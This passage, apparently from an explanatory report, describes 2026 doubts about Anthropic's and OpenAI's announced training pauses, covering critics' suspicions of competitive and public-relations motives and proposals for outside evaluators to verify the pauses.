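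Other critics suspect the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out in September that Amodei was asking the industry to slow down while his own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help the leader stay ahead. This objection applies more to Amodei's proposals for the whole industry than to Anthropic's delay in November, which gives its rivals a chance to catch up. By then, Anthropic had also raised $81 billion in its share sale, so it could better afford to wait.

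OpenAI faced similar doubts. Experts interviewed by a Russian business radio station questioned whether it would really give up time to its competitors and thought the September pause might be partly public relations (BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026)). Some Chinese readers of OpenAI's August announcement wondered whether developers would start using safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. 第一财经 noted that outsiders can hardly tell whether safety is the real reason.

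Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI safety standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the public needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require all leading developers to do the same. These evaluators could check whether a training run was really paused and why, and whether researchers were using a new model before its waiting period ended.
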